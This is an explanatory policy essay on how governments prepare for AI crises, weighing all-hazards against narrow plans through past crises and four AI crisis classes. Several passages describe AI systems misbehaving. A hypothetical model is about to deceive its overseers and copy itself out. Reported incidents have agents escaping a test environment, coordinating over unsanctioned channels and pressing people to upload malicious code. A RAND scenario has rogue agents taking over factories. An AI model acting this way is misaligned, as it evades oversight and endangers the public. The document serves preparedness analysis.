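# Designing government preparedness for AI crises: narrow plans and all-hazards plans

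## Broad and narrow emergency plans, and what counts as an AI crisis

Emergency preparedness is the work a government does before a crisis so that it can respond to one. It includes writing plans, assigning responsibilities, storing supplies, training staff and rehearsing. Governments have long prepared for floods, epidemics and terrorist attacks. In the past few years, researchers and some officials have begun to ask how governments should prepare for emergencies that artificial intelligence causes or makes worse. Much of the disagreement is about how closely to fit the preparations to particular threats.

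A scenario from RAND, a US research organisation, illustrates the choice. A cyberattack hits autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies across the United States. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are reported around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, officials learn that the attackers are AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with no person directing each step. Nobody controls the agents, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of this scenario, in which groups of 11 to 14 people played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had two hours to work out advice for the president.

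Ordinary emergency plans already cover much of the response, including who takes command, warns the public, gets the injured to hospital and restores water and power. The players also found measures worth taking before anyone knew who the attacker was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

The players had other needs with no ready answer. They could not trace the agents to an owner, or tell an accident from a deliberate release. They had no quick way to study the AI model behind the agents, because most people with the skills to do so work for private companies. They wanted to switch off only the most dangerous machines, but doubted that the government could do it, and they would have needed help from manufacturers, some of them abroad. The law is another gap. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI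 Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) consider the simpler case of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They raise three questions that a flood plan does not answer: who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what legal powers would let it demand access from the cloud company or order a shutdown.

The RAND exercise is evidence of which measures informed people would try to use in a crisis, but only weak evidence of which would work. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of them in a single session, and the designers deliberately emphasized loss of control in the scenario. Still, all four groups wanted a way to shut down selected machines and doubted that the government had one.

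### Planning for consequences

All-hazards planning means preparing general capabilities and procedures that work in many kinds of emergency, whatever the cause. A narrow plan covers one threat or scenario and has its own resources.

The case for all-hazards planning is that different causes produce similar consequences. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) points out in its standard guide for state and local planners, *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), that floods, wildfires and chemical releases can all force a town to evacuate people and open shelters. These hazards differ in speed and reach, but the work of moving and housing people is much the same, so planners can prepare for it once. Britain also prepares for the "common consequences" that many risks share, such as disrupted services and harm to health, according to the UK Government's *A Guide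 to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

Research on disasters gives this some support. Quarantelli (1994), in *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing*, drew on about four decades of social science to argue that good planning is generic. The same things make people believe a warning and leave their homes, whether the threat is a cyclone, a chemical spill, a tsunami or radioactive fallout. Medical responses also tend to go wrong in the same ways, with the less seriously injured treated first and some hospitals underused. If Quarantelli is right, a city that has fixed these problems for earthquakes has largely fixed them for an AI-enabled attack as well.

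However, Quarantelli made this claim only about human and organisational problems, and one of the paper's own examples counts against it, because how fast firefighters should act depends on what is burning. They normally rush to a fire, but they should hold back when unidentified chemicals are involved. Some fire departments have turned small chemical accidents into large ones by hurrying.

In the RAND scenario the cause matters even more. Players who suspected China saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. Players who suspected a rogue AI wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. The players saw no way to do both. One group also pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that any response would rely on, whereas a flood does not interfere with the people fighting it. Planning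 by consequence prepares governments well for the damage, but much less well for fighting whatever is causing it.

Real plans therefore lie on a scale between a single set of procedures for every emergency and a detailed script for one scenario, with dedicated staff and equipment. FEMA recommends a middle option, with a base plan for the tasks that recur in every emergency and added parts for hazards such as cyber incidents, pandemics and dam failures. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), the main early study of the American government's readiness for AI emergencies, also combines broad and narrow planning. It recommends formal plans for specific AI scenarios, along with measures that would be useful in more than one AI crisis, including a staffed hotline, a single AI emergency unit and a clearer division of work among agencies.

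### Four classes of AI crisis

A scenario describes a course of events in enough detail to ask who would have to do what. A crisis class is a group of scenarios that involve the same kind of threat. Mengesha and colleagues use four classes.

In an AI-enabled cyberattack, people or AI agents use AI to break into computer systems at a scale or speed that human hackers could not manage. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues presented senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France with a scenario in which criminals exploit a government-backed AI model for attacks (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). Such attacks are a concern partly because, as Sulmeyer argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), AI relieves the shortage of human experts that has done most to keep past cyber operations from having strategic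 effects.

In an AI-enabled biological attack, AI helps someone make or spread a pathogen. In Wasil and colleagues' version, users bypass the safeguards of a publicly released model and use it to help develop a biological weapon. Some of the capabilities a government would want for such an attack already exist for natural outbreaks. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which reports on RAND's biological exercise, includes better disease surveillance and early warning among its proposed capabilities.

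Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Wasil and colleagues imagine a company that uses a model to automate its AI research. Tests suggest that the model will soon be able to deceive its overseers reliably, and the safety staff fear that it could break out of the company's systems and copy itself to a distant data centre.

Power concentration is the use of AI by a person or small group to gain power that escapes ordinary checks. For example, a president could replace the officials and soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order with AI systems that would carry it out. Wasil and colleagues include no such scenario. Power concentration is the hardest of the four to plan for inside a government, because the people who hold the emergency powers may be the ones abusing them.

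The classes are useful for sorting scenarios, but in a real crisis officials will have to work out which class they are facing. RAND's scenario is designed to look like a cyberattack in the first week and a loss of control in the second, because a rogue AI would at first act through computer networks. Officials may have to begin responding before they know which plan applies. This favours having some capabilities that are useful whichever plan applies, and investing in ways to identify the right plan quickly.

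All four classes describe emergencies, but AI can also do harm slowly. In its planning, the UK Government distinguishes acute risks, which are distinct events that need a sudden response, such as a terrorist attack, from chronic risks, which do damage gradually over years. It assesses acute risks in the National Risk Register, its published list of serious risks, and uses a separate method for the 26 chronic risks in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). It counts the evolving impact of AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, but also requires the officials responsible for each acute risk to consider how AI might make it worse.

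The classification has practical effects. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios, and the minister, Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the existing register referred to AI as a chronic risk. But AI may both weaken institutions over a decade and cause a sudden emergency, and planning for the first does not establish whom to call in the second. Power concentration is hard to classify because it could happen through a coup on a specific date or through a slow takeover of ministries and courts that may have no such date.

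### Predicting and adapting

Planners are used to uncertainty. An engineer with a century of river records cannot predict when the next flood will come, but can estimate how often the water will pass a given height and build a flood wall to suit. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would give them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement over how to value the possible outcomes.

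Loss of control seems to involve all of these. Experts disagree about how an AI system would escape control, and there is no record of past cases for estimating how often it happens. The outcomes are also hard to value. Players in the RAND exercise wanted emergency measures that would themselves hurt the economy, but they had no estimate of how much.

Planners traditionally forecast the most likely or most damaging threats and prepare for those. Lempert and Miro, in *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)*, call this "predict-then-act" and explain that it works well when uncertainties are small but can break down when they are deep. Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments are mostly preparing for AI this way, and that this is unwise because even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as predicted. Their main example is Britain's planning for an influenza pandemic,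 which was poorly suited to Covid-19.

Suppose, for illustration, that officials think the most likely AI crisis has a 20 per cent chance of being the next one to occur. A plan fitted to that crisis alone will probably go unused. A general capability that helps in crises with a combined chance of 70 per cent is three and a half times as likely to be needed. If both cost the same, the narrow plan is the better choice only if it averts more than three and a half times as much harm when used. It might, because cutting off a runaway model could end a crisis, while good public warnings would only limit the damage. But under deep uncertainty, nobody can estimate either probability with confidence.

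The alternative is to prepare for many futures and adjust as evidence arrives. Planners imagine a wide range of scenarios and look for measures that do acceptably well in most of them. They also agree in advance on signposts, which are conditions that trigger a review of the plan or a new investment. Mengesha and colleagues call this approach "monitor-and-adapt" and note that US defence planners and Dutch flood engineers already use it.

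Choosing capabilities from a set of scenarios still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose the scenarios. Of the 15 that once guided American preparedness, 12 involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also skewed towards terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their own method has this weakness. If every scenario counts equally, kinds of crisis with more scenarios are implicitly treated as more likely.

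Adapting is also different from planning broadly. Mengesha and colleagues recommend measures that help in many futures, but they also recommend cheap protection against the most severe ones, and that protection may be quite narrow. A forecaster who concludes that several threats are about equally likely could spend everything on general capabilities.

### Being ready in time

Prevention is meant to stop a crisis from happening, while preparedness, in the sense that matters most here, determines how well a government copes once one has begun. For example, testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release is prevention, and being able to cut it off after release is preparedness. Writers do not always separate the two. Wasil and colleagues count prevention as part of emergency preparedness, and FEMA treats prevention and response as separate missions within a single preparedness system.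 Some measures do both jobs. Securing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, makes theft less likely and spares the government a crisis in which a foreign power holds a copy that nobody can recall.

Governments should prepare to respond to AI crises even if they also work to prevent them. Smith and colleagues doubt that the US government can deal with advanced AI mainly by making policy in advance, because the effects are so large and hard to specify. They expect policy to develop through crises. RAND (2026) has since suggested that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem as companies and governments build AI agents into complex systems.

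In an incident, a government needs a set of capabilities, meaning things it can do to a given target, such as cutting off a deployed AI model. Mengesha and colleagues write each capability as a verb and an object, so containing computing hardware and containing a model are different capabilities. Their standard is strict enough to exclude "respond to rogue AI", even though that phrase also has a verb and an object.

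They then ask whether a generally competent government could carry out the action in the time the scenario allows without having prepared for it specifically. If not, the government has to build the capability beforehand. For example, a law might let a minister order a cloud company to shut down a customer's machines. To stop a model running there, officials would still have to find out which machines are running it, know whom to reach at the company in the middle of the night, and make sure the order travels over a line the attacker does not control. The players in the RAND exercise recognized this need for preparation and also suggested that off-switches might have to be physically built into robots and vehicles, which would be very hard to arrange during an emergency.

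Quarantelli made the same point about disasters in general. Communities sometimes believe they are prepared because they have a written plan, and writing it can take the place of the meetings, drills and mutual-aid agreements that would have prepared them.

A government preparing for AI crises has to settle three questions. The first is how much to invest in capabilities that many emergencies require, and how much in those that only an AI crisis, or perhaps only one class of AI crisis, would require. The second is whether comparing the four classes reveals gaps that specialists in each would miss. For example, the cyber and biological plans might share an unstated dependence on one overstretched team of AI analysts. The third is how specific the plans should be. FEMA warns planners against documents so detailed that responders never use them and against ones so general that they give no direction,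 and it describes balancing the two as one of the hard parts of planning.

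## What past crises show about broad and narrow preparation

For decades, governments have prepared for crises with both broad and narrow plans, but the record is hard to interpret. A response can fail because officials planned for the wrong thing, or because nobody carried out a reasonable plan. A broader plan would help only with the first problem, and both problems occurred in the best-documented cases.

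### Britain's influenza plan

In 2019, people in Britain and abroad widely believed that Britain was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

The government's risk assessment contained two scenarios for human infectious disease. In the 2019 edition, an influenza pandemic made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people. The other scenario, with 200 deaths, covered every other new disease. Officials based its scale on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a severe illness caused by a coronavirus. They had no scenario for a new disease other than influenza that spread as widely as an influenza pandemic.

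Preparations followed the same division. A national strategy, written in 2011, covered influenza. A separate health service programme covered rare and deadly infections, and opened four treatment centres for airborne diseases with two beds each. The 2011 strategy was meant to be adaptable to other respiratory diseases, which officials summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* states that the government had never properly tested the strategy, and neither applied nor adapted it when Covid-19 arrived. In effect, officials had mistaken a narrow plan for a broad one.

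Above all, Britain lacked a system of testing, contact tracing and isolation that could grow with an outbreak. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* recounts that the country gave up community testing in spring 2020, just as cases were taking off. Yet contact tracing was already routine for the rare infections. Hallett thinks that if officials had considered the two programmes together, they would have made those routines scalable. This supports comparing plans across threats, because each programme looked reasonable on its own and the gap was between them.

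The influenza plan was also a poor plan for influenza. Planners assumed that nobody could contain a new virus, so they prepared to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 struck, told the inquiry that this was a much bigger mistake than preparing for influenza instead of a coronavirus. Hancock had been responsible for the strategy since 2018 and had reason to blame a doctrine that predated him. But Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed, saying that the government had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic. If they are right, adding scenarios would not have been enough, because planners could still have prepared only to manage the deaths in each one.

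The government also failed to finish work that its exercises had identified. In February 2016 health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in an exercise called Alice. They listed 12 actions, including planning how to scale up a diagnostic test, writing a briefing on South Korea's recent outbreak and comparing the costs of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone, and the briefing and the quarantine work were among those left undone. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. It produced 22 detailed lessons, and work on 14 of them was still incomplete in June 2020.

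One reason for the delay in pandemic preparation was that Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal, took staff away from it. Hallett doubts that the Cygnus work would have met its deadline even without Yellowhammer. Ministers also said that Yellowhammer had left the government with about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy, and the inquiry heard that it had brought larger stocks of critical medicines and a better understanding of supply chains. The ministers were defending their own decisions, but their claim is plausible. If it is right, a narrow plan for one crisis delayed preparation for another but also supplied some of what the response needed.

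How much of the failure came from planning too narrowly is hard to say. Exercise Alice suggests that some officials had imagined a dangerous coronavirus. But its scenario involved only 50 confirmed cases, so even if officials had completed every action from the exercise, they might have built far too little capacity. The narrow choice of scenarios best explains which capabilities were missing, and poor execution explains why they stayed missing despite repeated warnings.

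The most relevant of Hallett's ten recommendations is to stop relying on a single worst case for each risk and to assess a range of scenarios, including how risks combine and what the country can actually do. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, had told the inquiry that the secretariat lacked the capacity to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios. This is a serious objection, and it is stronger for AI, where the scenarios are more varied. Patrick Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, suggested a way around it by noting that although governments cannot keep a specific response ready for every scenario, some generic capabilities are useful in many of them.

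The government has accepted more of the diagnosis than of the proposed reorganisation. Hallett wanted to abolish the system in which one department leads on each risk, at least for emergencies that affect the whole country, and to create an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness. In its July 2025 update, the UK government (2025) kept the lead departments, but the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, now shares leadership on the largest risks. The government chose panels of outside experts over a new statutory body and judged that a single strategy for the whole UK would be unwieldy.

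The change is larger for pandemics. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* (2026) replaced the 2011 document in March, and ministers announced it together with £1 billion for health protection. It commits the government to having response plans ready for the five main routes of infection: respiratory, oral, by blood or sex, by touch, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. Planning by route is a compromise between one plan for influenza and one plan for everything. A respiratory plan should be useful against many respiratory viruses, including unknown ones, because masks and ventilation work similarly against all of them.

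Reform is slower outside health. The Cabinet Office's 2026 progress report on *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* describes an internal assessment of all 23 national response capabilities, the first to include a team assigned to challenge the findings. It also mentions a national pandemic exercise, PEGASUS. But officials still plan against one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. They are reviewing whether to use several, and will apply the results starting in 2027.

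### Terrorism scenarios and a hurricane

After the September 2001 attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security wrote the 15 National Planning Scenarios, which focused heavily on terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues blame these scenarios for skewing the Target Capabilities List, which set out what emergency services across the country should be able to do.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, gave a more mixed picture in July 2005. It found that 30 of the 36 capabilities then listed applied to natural disasters and accidents as well as to terrorist attacks. The differences were mostly in prevention. So a lopsided set of scenarios can still produce a fairly general list of capabilities, because bombs and earthquakes both leave injured people and damaged buildings. But almost three of every four grant dollars for first responders went to programmes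 explicitly focused on terrorism, so the bias may matter more when officials decide which capabilities to pay for first.

Hurricane Katrina struck the following month. Few governments have had a narrow plan that so closely matched the event that followed. A major hurricane was one of the three scenarios that did not involve terrorism, and in a 2004 exercise, federal, state and local officials had worked through a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded New Orleans.

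Planning for a major hurricane did not prevent a poor response to Hurricane Katrina. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a report by a House of Representatives committee, found that officials had not finished acting on the lessons of the Hurricane Pam exercise. It also found that the governor and the mayor had adequate warning 56 hours before the storm arrived, but that a mandatory evacuation order for New Orleans came only 19 hours before. A broader list of capabilities would not have corrected either failure. The emphasis on terrorism probably drew money and attention away from natural disasters, but its effect on the response is much harder to trace than that of the late evacuation.

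### When specific preparation worked

South Korea is the standard example of a country that prepared for a particular threat and benefited. In 2015 a traveller brought MERS home from the Middle East, the disease spread through hospitals, and the authorities quarantined about 17,000 people. Afterwards the country added spare isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It detected Covid-19 cases in January 2020 and soon began identifying and isolating people who might spread the virus. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, also expanded testing quickly and restricted travel early.

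The evidence that the reforms caused the success is weaker than the story suggests. Hallett takes this account largely from the witness statement of Jeremy Hunt, Britain's health secretary from 2012 to 2018, who argued that Britain should have learned from Asia and that doing so could have spared it the first lockdown. South Korea and Taiwan also differed from Britain in their border controls and in how recently their people had lived through a frightening outbreak, and two countries are too few to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the laboratories. There is at least a clear way the laboratories could have helped, since a country cannot quickly isolate infected people if it has no way to find them.

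In response to MERS, South Korea bought laboratories and beds that would be useful against almost any contagious disease for which there is a test, instead of writing a narrow plan for the next MERS outbreak. That breadth is probably why they were still useful when a different coronavirus appeared.

Britain drew similar lessons from SARS on paper. Exercises in 2003 and 2004 showed the need for contact tracing, quarantine and spare hospital capacity. But Britain had hardly any SARS cases, and the 2009 swine flu pandemic was mild, which Hallett believes gave its governments a false sense of security. Governments seem to find it easier to build a capability after a damaging emergency than after an exercise shows they need it.

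The year 2000 problem is a purer case of narrow preparation. Many programs stored years as two digits, so computers might have treated 2000 as 1900 and failed. Organisations spent years finding and correcting the dates, and very little went wrong on the day. The US Commerce Department estimated that this work cost the country about $100 billion.

That result is consistent with both a successful repair and an exaggerated threat. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the work was unnecessary, because countries and organisations that had done little also escaped serious trouble. Defenders of the effort reply that those countries relied less on computers and received corrected software from companies that had done the work elsewhere. Nobody compared organisations that made the repairs with similar organisations, using similar systems, that did not, which would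 have settled the question. Either way, conditions were unusually good for a narrow plan, because engineers knew what the defect was, when it would matter and how to fix it.

### Whether general preparedness scores predict results

Individual cases can be read selectively, so researchers have also compared many countries at once. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on the strength of their health systems and their political and social conditions. The United States ranked first and Britain second, but both then lost far more people to Covid-19 than many countries with lower scores.

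*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, compared infection and death rates in 177 countries and territories up to September 2021, adjusting for factors such as age. Scores on the preparedness indices had no meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Higher trust, both between people and in government, was associated with fewer infections. The researchers estimated that, if the associations were causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by about 40 per cent, and doing the same for trust in government would have reduced them by about 13 per cent.

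Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure*. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, because countries with weak health systems miss many Covid-19 deaths and look better than they should. They also adjusted for age, because rich, high-scoring countries tend to have older populations. After these adjustments, higher scores were associated with lower mortality across 183 countries, although the United States still did much worse than expected from its score. Some of the researchers had helped to produce the index, but their adjustments address real flaws in the simpler comparisons.

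The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different outcomes. General preparedness probably helps somewhat, but its effect is small enough to disappear when the data are poor or when leaders do not use what they have. An index can record whether a country has laboratories and a plan much better than it can record whether ministers will act on the plan or the public will cooperate. Nobody has scored countries on narrow preparation in a comparable way, so it is unclear whether it would have predicted results any better.

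### Institutions that existed beforehand

In March 2026, researchers at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, considered when a crisis leads to lasting improvements in how governments manage a danger. They looked at the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and Covid-19, and concluded that crises speed up the use of existing laws, forums and procedures but rarely produce new ones.

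In the financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries already had staff, data and legal powers, which they used to lend to banks and guarantee their debts. The G20, which had been a less important forum, became the main place for governments to coordinate economic policy, and the Financial Stability Board grew out of an older body. Chatham House adds that the crisis hit all the major economies in much the same way and that officials understood how it was spreading, so cooperating was in everyone's interest.

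The American bank rescue, however, needed a new law, which the House of Representatives voted down before Congress passed a revised version in October 2008. So governments can create important powers during a crisis, although in this case that took time while markets were falling, and an experienced treasury and central bank were already there to use the money.

The WannaCry ransomware, which locked files and demanded payment, was a smaller test. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. It affected over a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. Britain had recently set up a National Cyber Security Centre, whose experts had enough credibility to coordinate the response, largely through informal contacts with private companies. Even so, some trusts shut down their own systems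 because they had not received central advice early enough.

The network may deserve little credit for ending the attack, because an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying an internet domain name. The attackers had exploited a known flaw, so the most valuable preparation would have been routine software maintenance in each hospital, which neither general crisis plans nor dramatic scenarios include.

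Covid-19 is the one case here in which international coordination failed. The World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020 but could not enforce a common response, and governments acted separately. They argued over the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. An institution therefore has to be in place before the crisis and also have the authority to enforce a common response.

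These conclusions come from desk research and interviews about three crises, which the researchers chose because the responses differed. They concern governance after a crisis more than saving lives during one, and Chatham House acknowledges that people still dispute whether the financial response succeeded. But the finding about timing agrees with the British inquiry, which found that ministers had to invent policy on quarantine and mass testing during the emergency.

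### What carries over to AI

The cases most strongly support preparing for a class of threats. Britain's influenza plan was too narrow, while South Korea's laboratories were useful because they could be used against many infections. A similar investment for AI would be the ability to find and cut off a dangerous model, whether a criminal is misusing it or it is acting on its own. A detailed plan for one scenario would be more like the Hurricane Pam exercise, which was of limited use even when almost exactly that scenario occurred.

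AI planners can also check for the gap that British officials left between their plans. Those officials had one plan for a vast emergency and another for a tiny one, but the real crisis had the scale of the first and needed the methods of the second. Governments could leave a similar gap if, for example, their cyber agencies prepare for national attacks while a small AI team prepares to investigate a single faulty model. Neither group would be ready for a faulty model that had spread to thousands of companies.

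Other lessons from past crises apply less well to AI. In a pandemic, governments can use hospitals, laboratories and quarantine laws that they have had for generations. In an AI crisis, private companies hold most of the information about what the systems can do and how they fail. Chatham House lists emergency shutdown mechanisms, methods of tracing an incident to its source and systems for monitoring AI among the tools that do not yet exist at scale. Relying on existing tools and institutions is good advice for financial crises, but governments have few of them for some AI crises. This strengthens the case for spending on AI-specific capabilities, even though the historical cases mostly favour general ones.

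Several countries already have AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and have agreements with the companies that make them. Chatham House proposes giving these institutes formal roles in a crisis and basing rapid-response teams on their international network. It also recommends drafting agreements in advance. The United States did this with limits on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Such a draft is narrow, but it takes few resources to keep, so it can be worthwhile even if governments probably won't need it.

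Cooperation may be harder in an AI crisis than it was in 2008. Bankers and officials broadly understood how the financial crisis was spreading, whereas the players in RAND's exercise could not tell whether China or a rogue AI was attacking them. Their uncertainty is closer to the dispute over the origins of Covid-19, with the added danger that a wrong answer could start a war. Governments may also be less lucky than they were with WannaCry. The ransomware could not respond when a researcher found its weakness, but a capable AI agent might notice the countermeasure and change its methods.

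Finally, South Korea and Taiwan learned from outbreaks that ended. Governments may get similar warnings about AI-enabled cyberattacks, which can be damaging without being catastrophic. They cannot count on such warnings about loss of control or power concentration, where the first serious case might be difficult to reverse. If early incidents are mild, officials could also become falsely reassured, as they did in Britain after swine flu.

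## Taking stock: which AI crises existing government plans cover

Some mild early incidents have already happened. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, each reported that AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. Britain's minister for AI described the incidents to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days over a channel their operators had not intended. Some agents tried to get real people to do things such as upload malicious code to the internet.

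None of these incidents was a crisis. They all began in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards that the operators had deliberately reduced. Narayan thought that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them, but added that the affected organisations had all met their countries' cybersecurity standards. Presumably the lapses were mostly by whoever ran the agents, in which case an organisation that follows every rule can still have someone else's agent get into its systems.

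A planner can use incidents like these to check whether an existing system covers AI crises by name, who leads the response, who receives warnings, who has a plan for acting on them, and which of the four crisis classes no department clearly covers. Britain and the United States have reasonable answers to these questions for AI-enabled cyberattacks, partial answers for biological attacks, and few for loss of control or power concentration.

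Public documents don't show every plan, because governments also plan in secret. Britain is updating its "War Books", classified crisis plans that officials last revised in 2004, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). The new versions may well cover rogue AI agents, but cloud companies, hospitals and local councils would have to carry out much of any response, and they can't prepare for their part in a plan they haven't seen.

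### AI in Britain's risk registers

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment and is meant for emergency planners, including those in businesses and charities. The government added seven risks to this edition and named five of them in its announcement: interference in democratic processes, "digital resilience failure", and cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. The Cabinet Office linked the new cyber risks to the rapid spread of AI. In these entries attackers use AI, and none of the five risks is an AI system failing by itself or escaping control.

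The government does not expect the new cyberattacks to be catastrophic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the government gives all three a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent and a "moderate" impact, which allows for up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. A water company that lost control of its systems could need several months to recover.

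Digital resilience failure may be the most useful of the five for AI planners. It doesn't require an attacker, since officials based it on lessons from July 2024, when a fault at the security company CrowdStrike caused IT outages. Communications, transport, border control, banking and the emergency services could all stop working. The likelihood ratings range from 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent, and the impact ratings from moderate to catastrophic. An AI model that failed in thousands of companies at once could do similar damage, so a council that has planned how to run its services through a digital outage has prepared for part of that crisis. That preparation would help much less if the fault were hard to repair, for example if an AI agent copied itself and came back after engineers had removed it.

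The government's *Chronic risks analysis* has an entry on AI that covers biased decisions, lost jobs, fraud, disinformation, tampering with training data and a possible AI arms race. The entry also links AI to two acute risks, cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but does not mention loss of control. The measures it lists against AI risks are an institute, a health service laboratory and a security research programme, none of which is a way to respond to an emergency.

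The UK Government considered the usual estimates of probability and impact less effective for chronic, long-term risks, so officials reasonably used workshops about possible futures instead. But if a government treats AI as a chronic risk and lists its acute effects only under other headings, an AI emergency that fits none of those headings may have no one planning for it.

In the February 2026 answer that described AI as a chronic risk, Jarvis also told Parliament that the science department kept its own register of AI risks, which included loss-of-control scenarios. But emergency planners outside government work mainly from the national register, so a scenario listed only in the department's register may never reach them.

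In March the same member of Parliament got an answer to a more direct question about what mechanisms coordinated preparations for loss of control across government. Narayan, then a junior minister in the science department, replied that the AI Security Institute was studying whether models could evade human control, and that a funding consortium was distributing up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human goals. Narayan did not name a committee, lead official or plan. A short parliamentary answer is weak evidence that nothing existed, but a minister would probably have mentioned a coordinating committee if there had been one.

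BCS's *all change in government departments for the tech sector* describes a later reorganisation in which the science department seems to have disappeared. It is unclear who now keeps the AI risk register. Lists of risks are easy to lose when departments are reorganised. If a department has to maintain staff and equipment for a risk, its successor inherits something more visible.

### Who would lead in Britain

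In the UK, the emergency services, councils and companies such as utilities handle most emergencies locally, according to the UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*. Central government helps when an emergency is too large or complex for them, with the lead department for that risk in charge. That department is supposed to identify the risk beforehand and check that the arrangements for planning, response and recovery are adequate.

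*The Amber Book*, the Cabinet Office's crisis handbook for central government, builds on this model. Officials revised it in 2025 for the first time in more than a decade. Markson (2025) reported in *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office* that the revision created a new senior role in crisis response and set out the Cabinet Office's larger part in the biggest crises.

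An escaped AI agent fits this arrangement badly. People in a valley notice when it floods, but an agent spreading through rented servers has no obvious locality, so a company or a national agency would probably have to raise the alarm. Central government would then have to decide which body should handle it. The National Cyber Security Centre would be the natural one to call if the incident looked like a hack, but the experts on models behaving strangely are at the AI Security Institute. Officials could lose hours deciding between them, and the RAND scenario suggests that their first impression might be wrong.

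Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that government officials were developing plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport were involved. Narayan did not say which of them would be in charge during an incident.

Another candidate is the AI Taskforce, which the government created in July with Patrick Vallance as its chair. The government also moved responsibility for the AI Security Institute to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet that month. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) describes the taskforce's work as directing the government's AI strategy, improving public services and promoting growth, with no role in a crisis. Moving the institute could still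 help, because its scientists now have fewer departments between them and the prime minister. But one of the summer's incidents happened at the institute, which stopped the relevant tests, investigated itself and published the results. That was a sensible response to a small incident, but in a large one ministers would want advice from people who had not caused it, so the institute can't be their only source of expertise.

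### How the United States divides the work

The United States was already planning for AI incidents in July 2025, when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. Four months later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assessed the plan in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025). The paper credits the plan with laying a foundation for noticing AI risks, changing policy quickly and responding to incidents. But it calls the plan a high-level blueprint that left gaps in coverage and did not settle how agencies would carry it out or with what authority.

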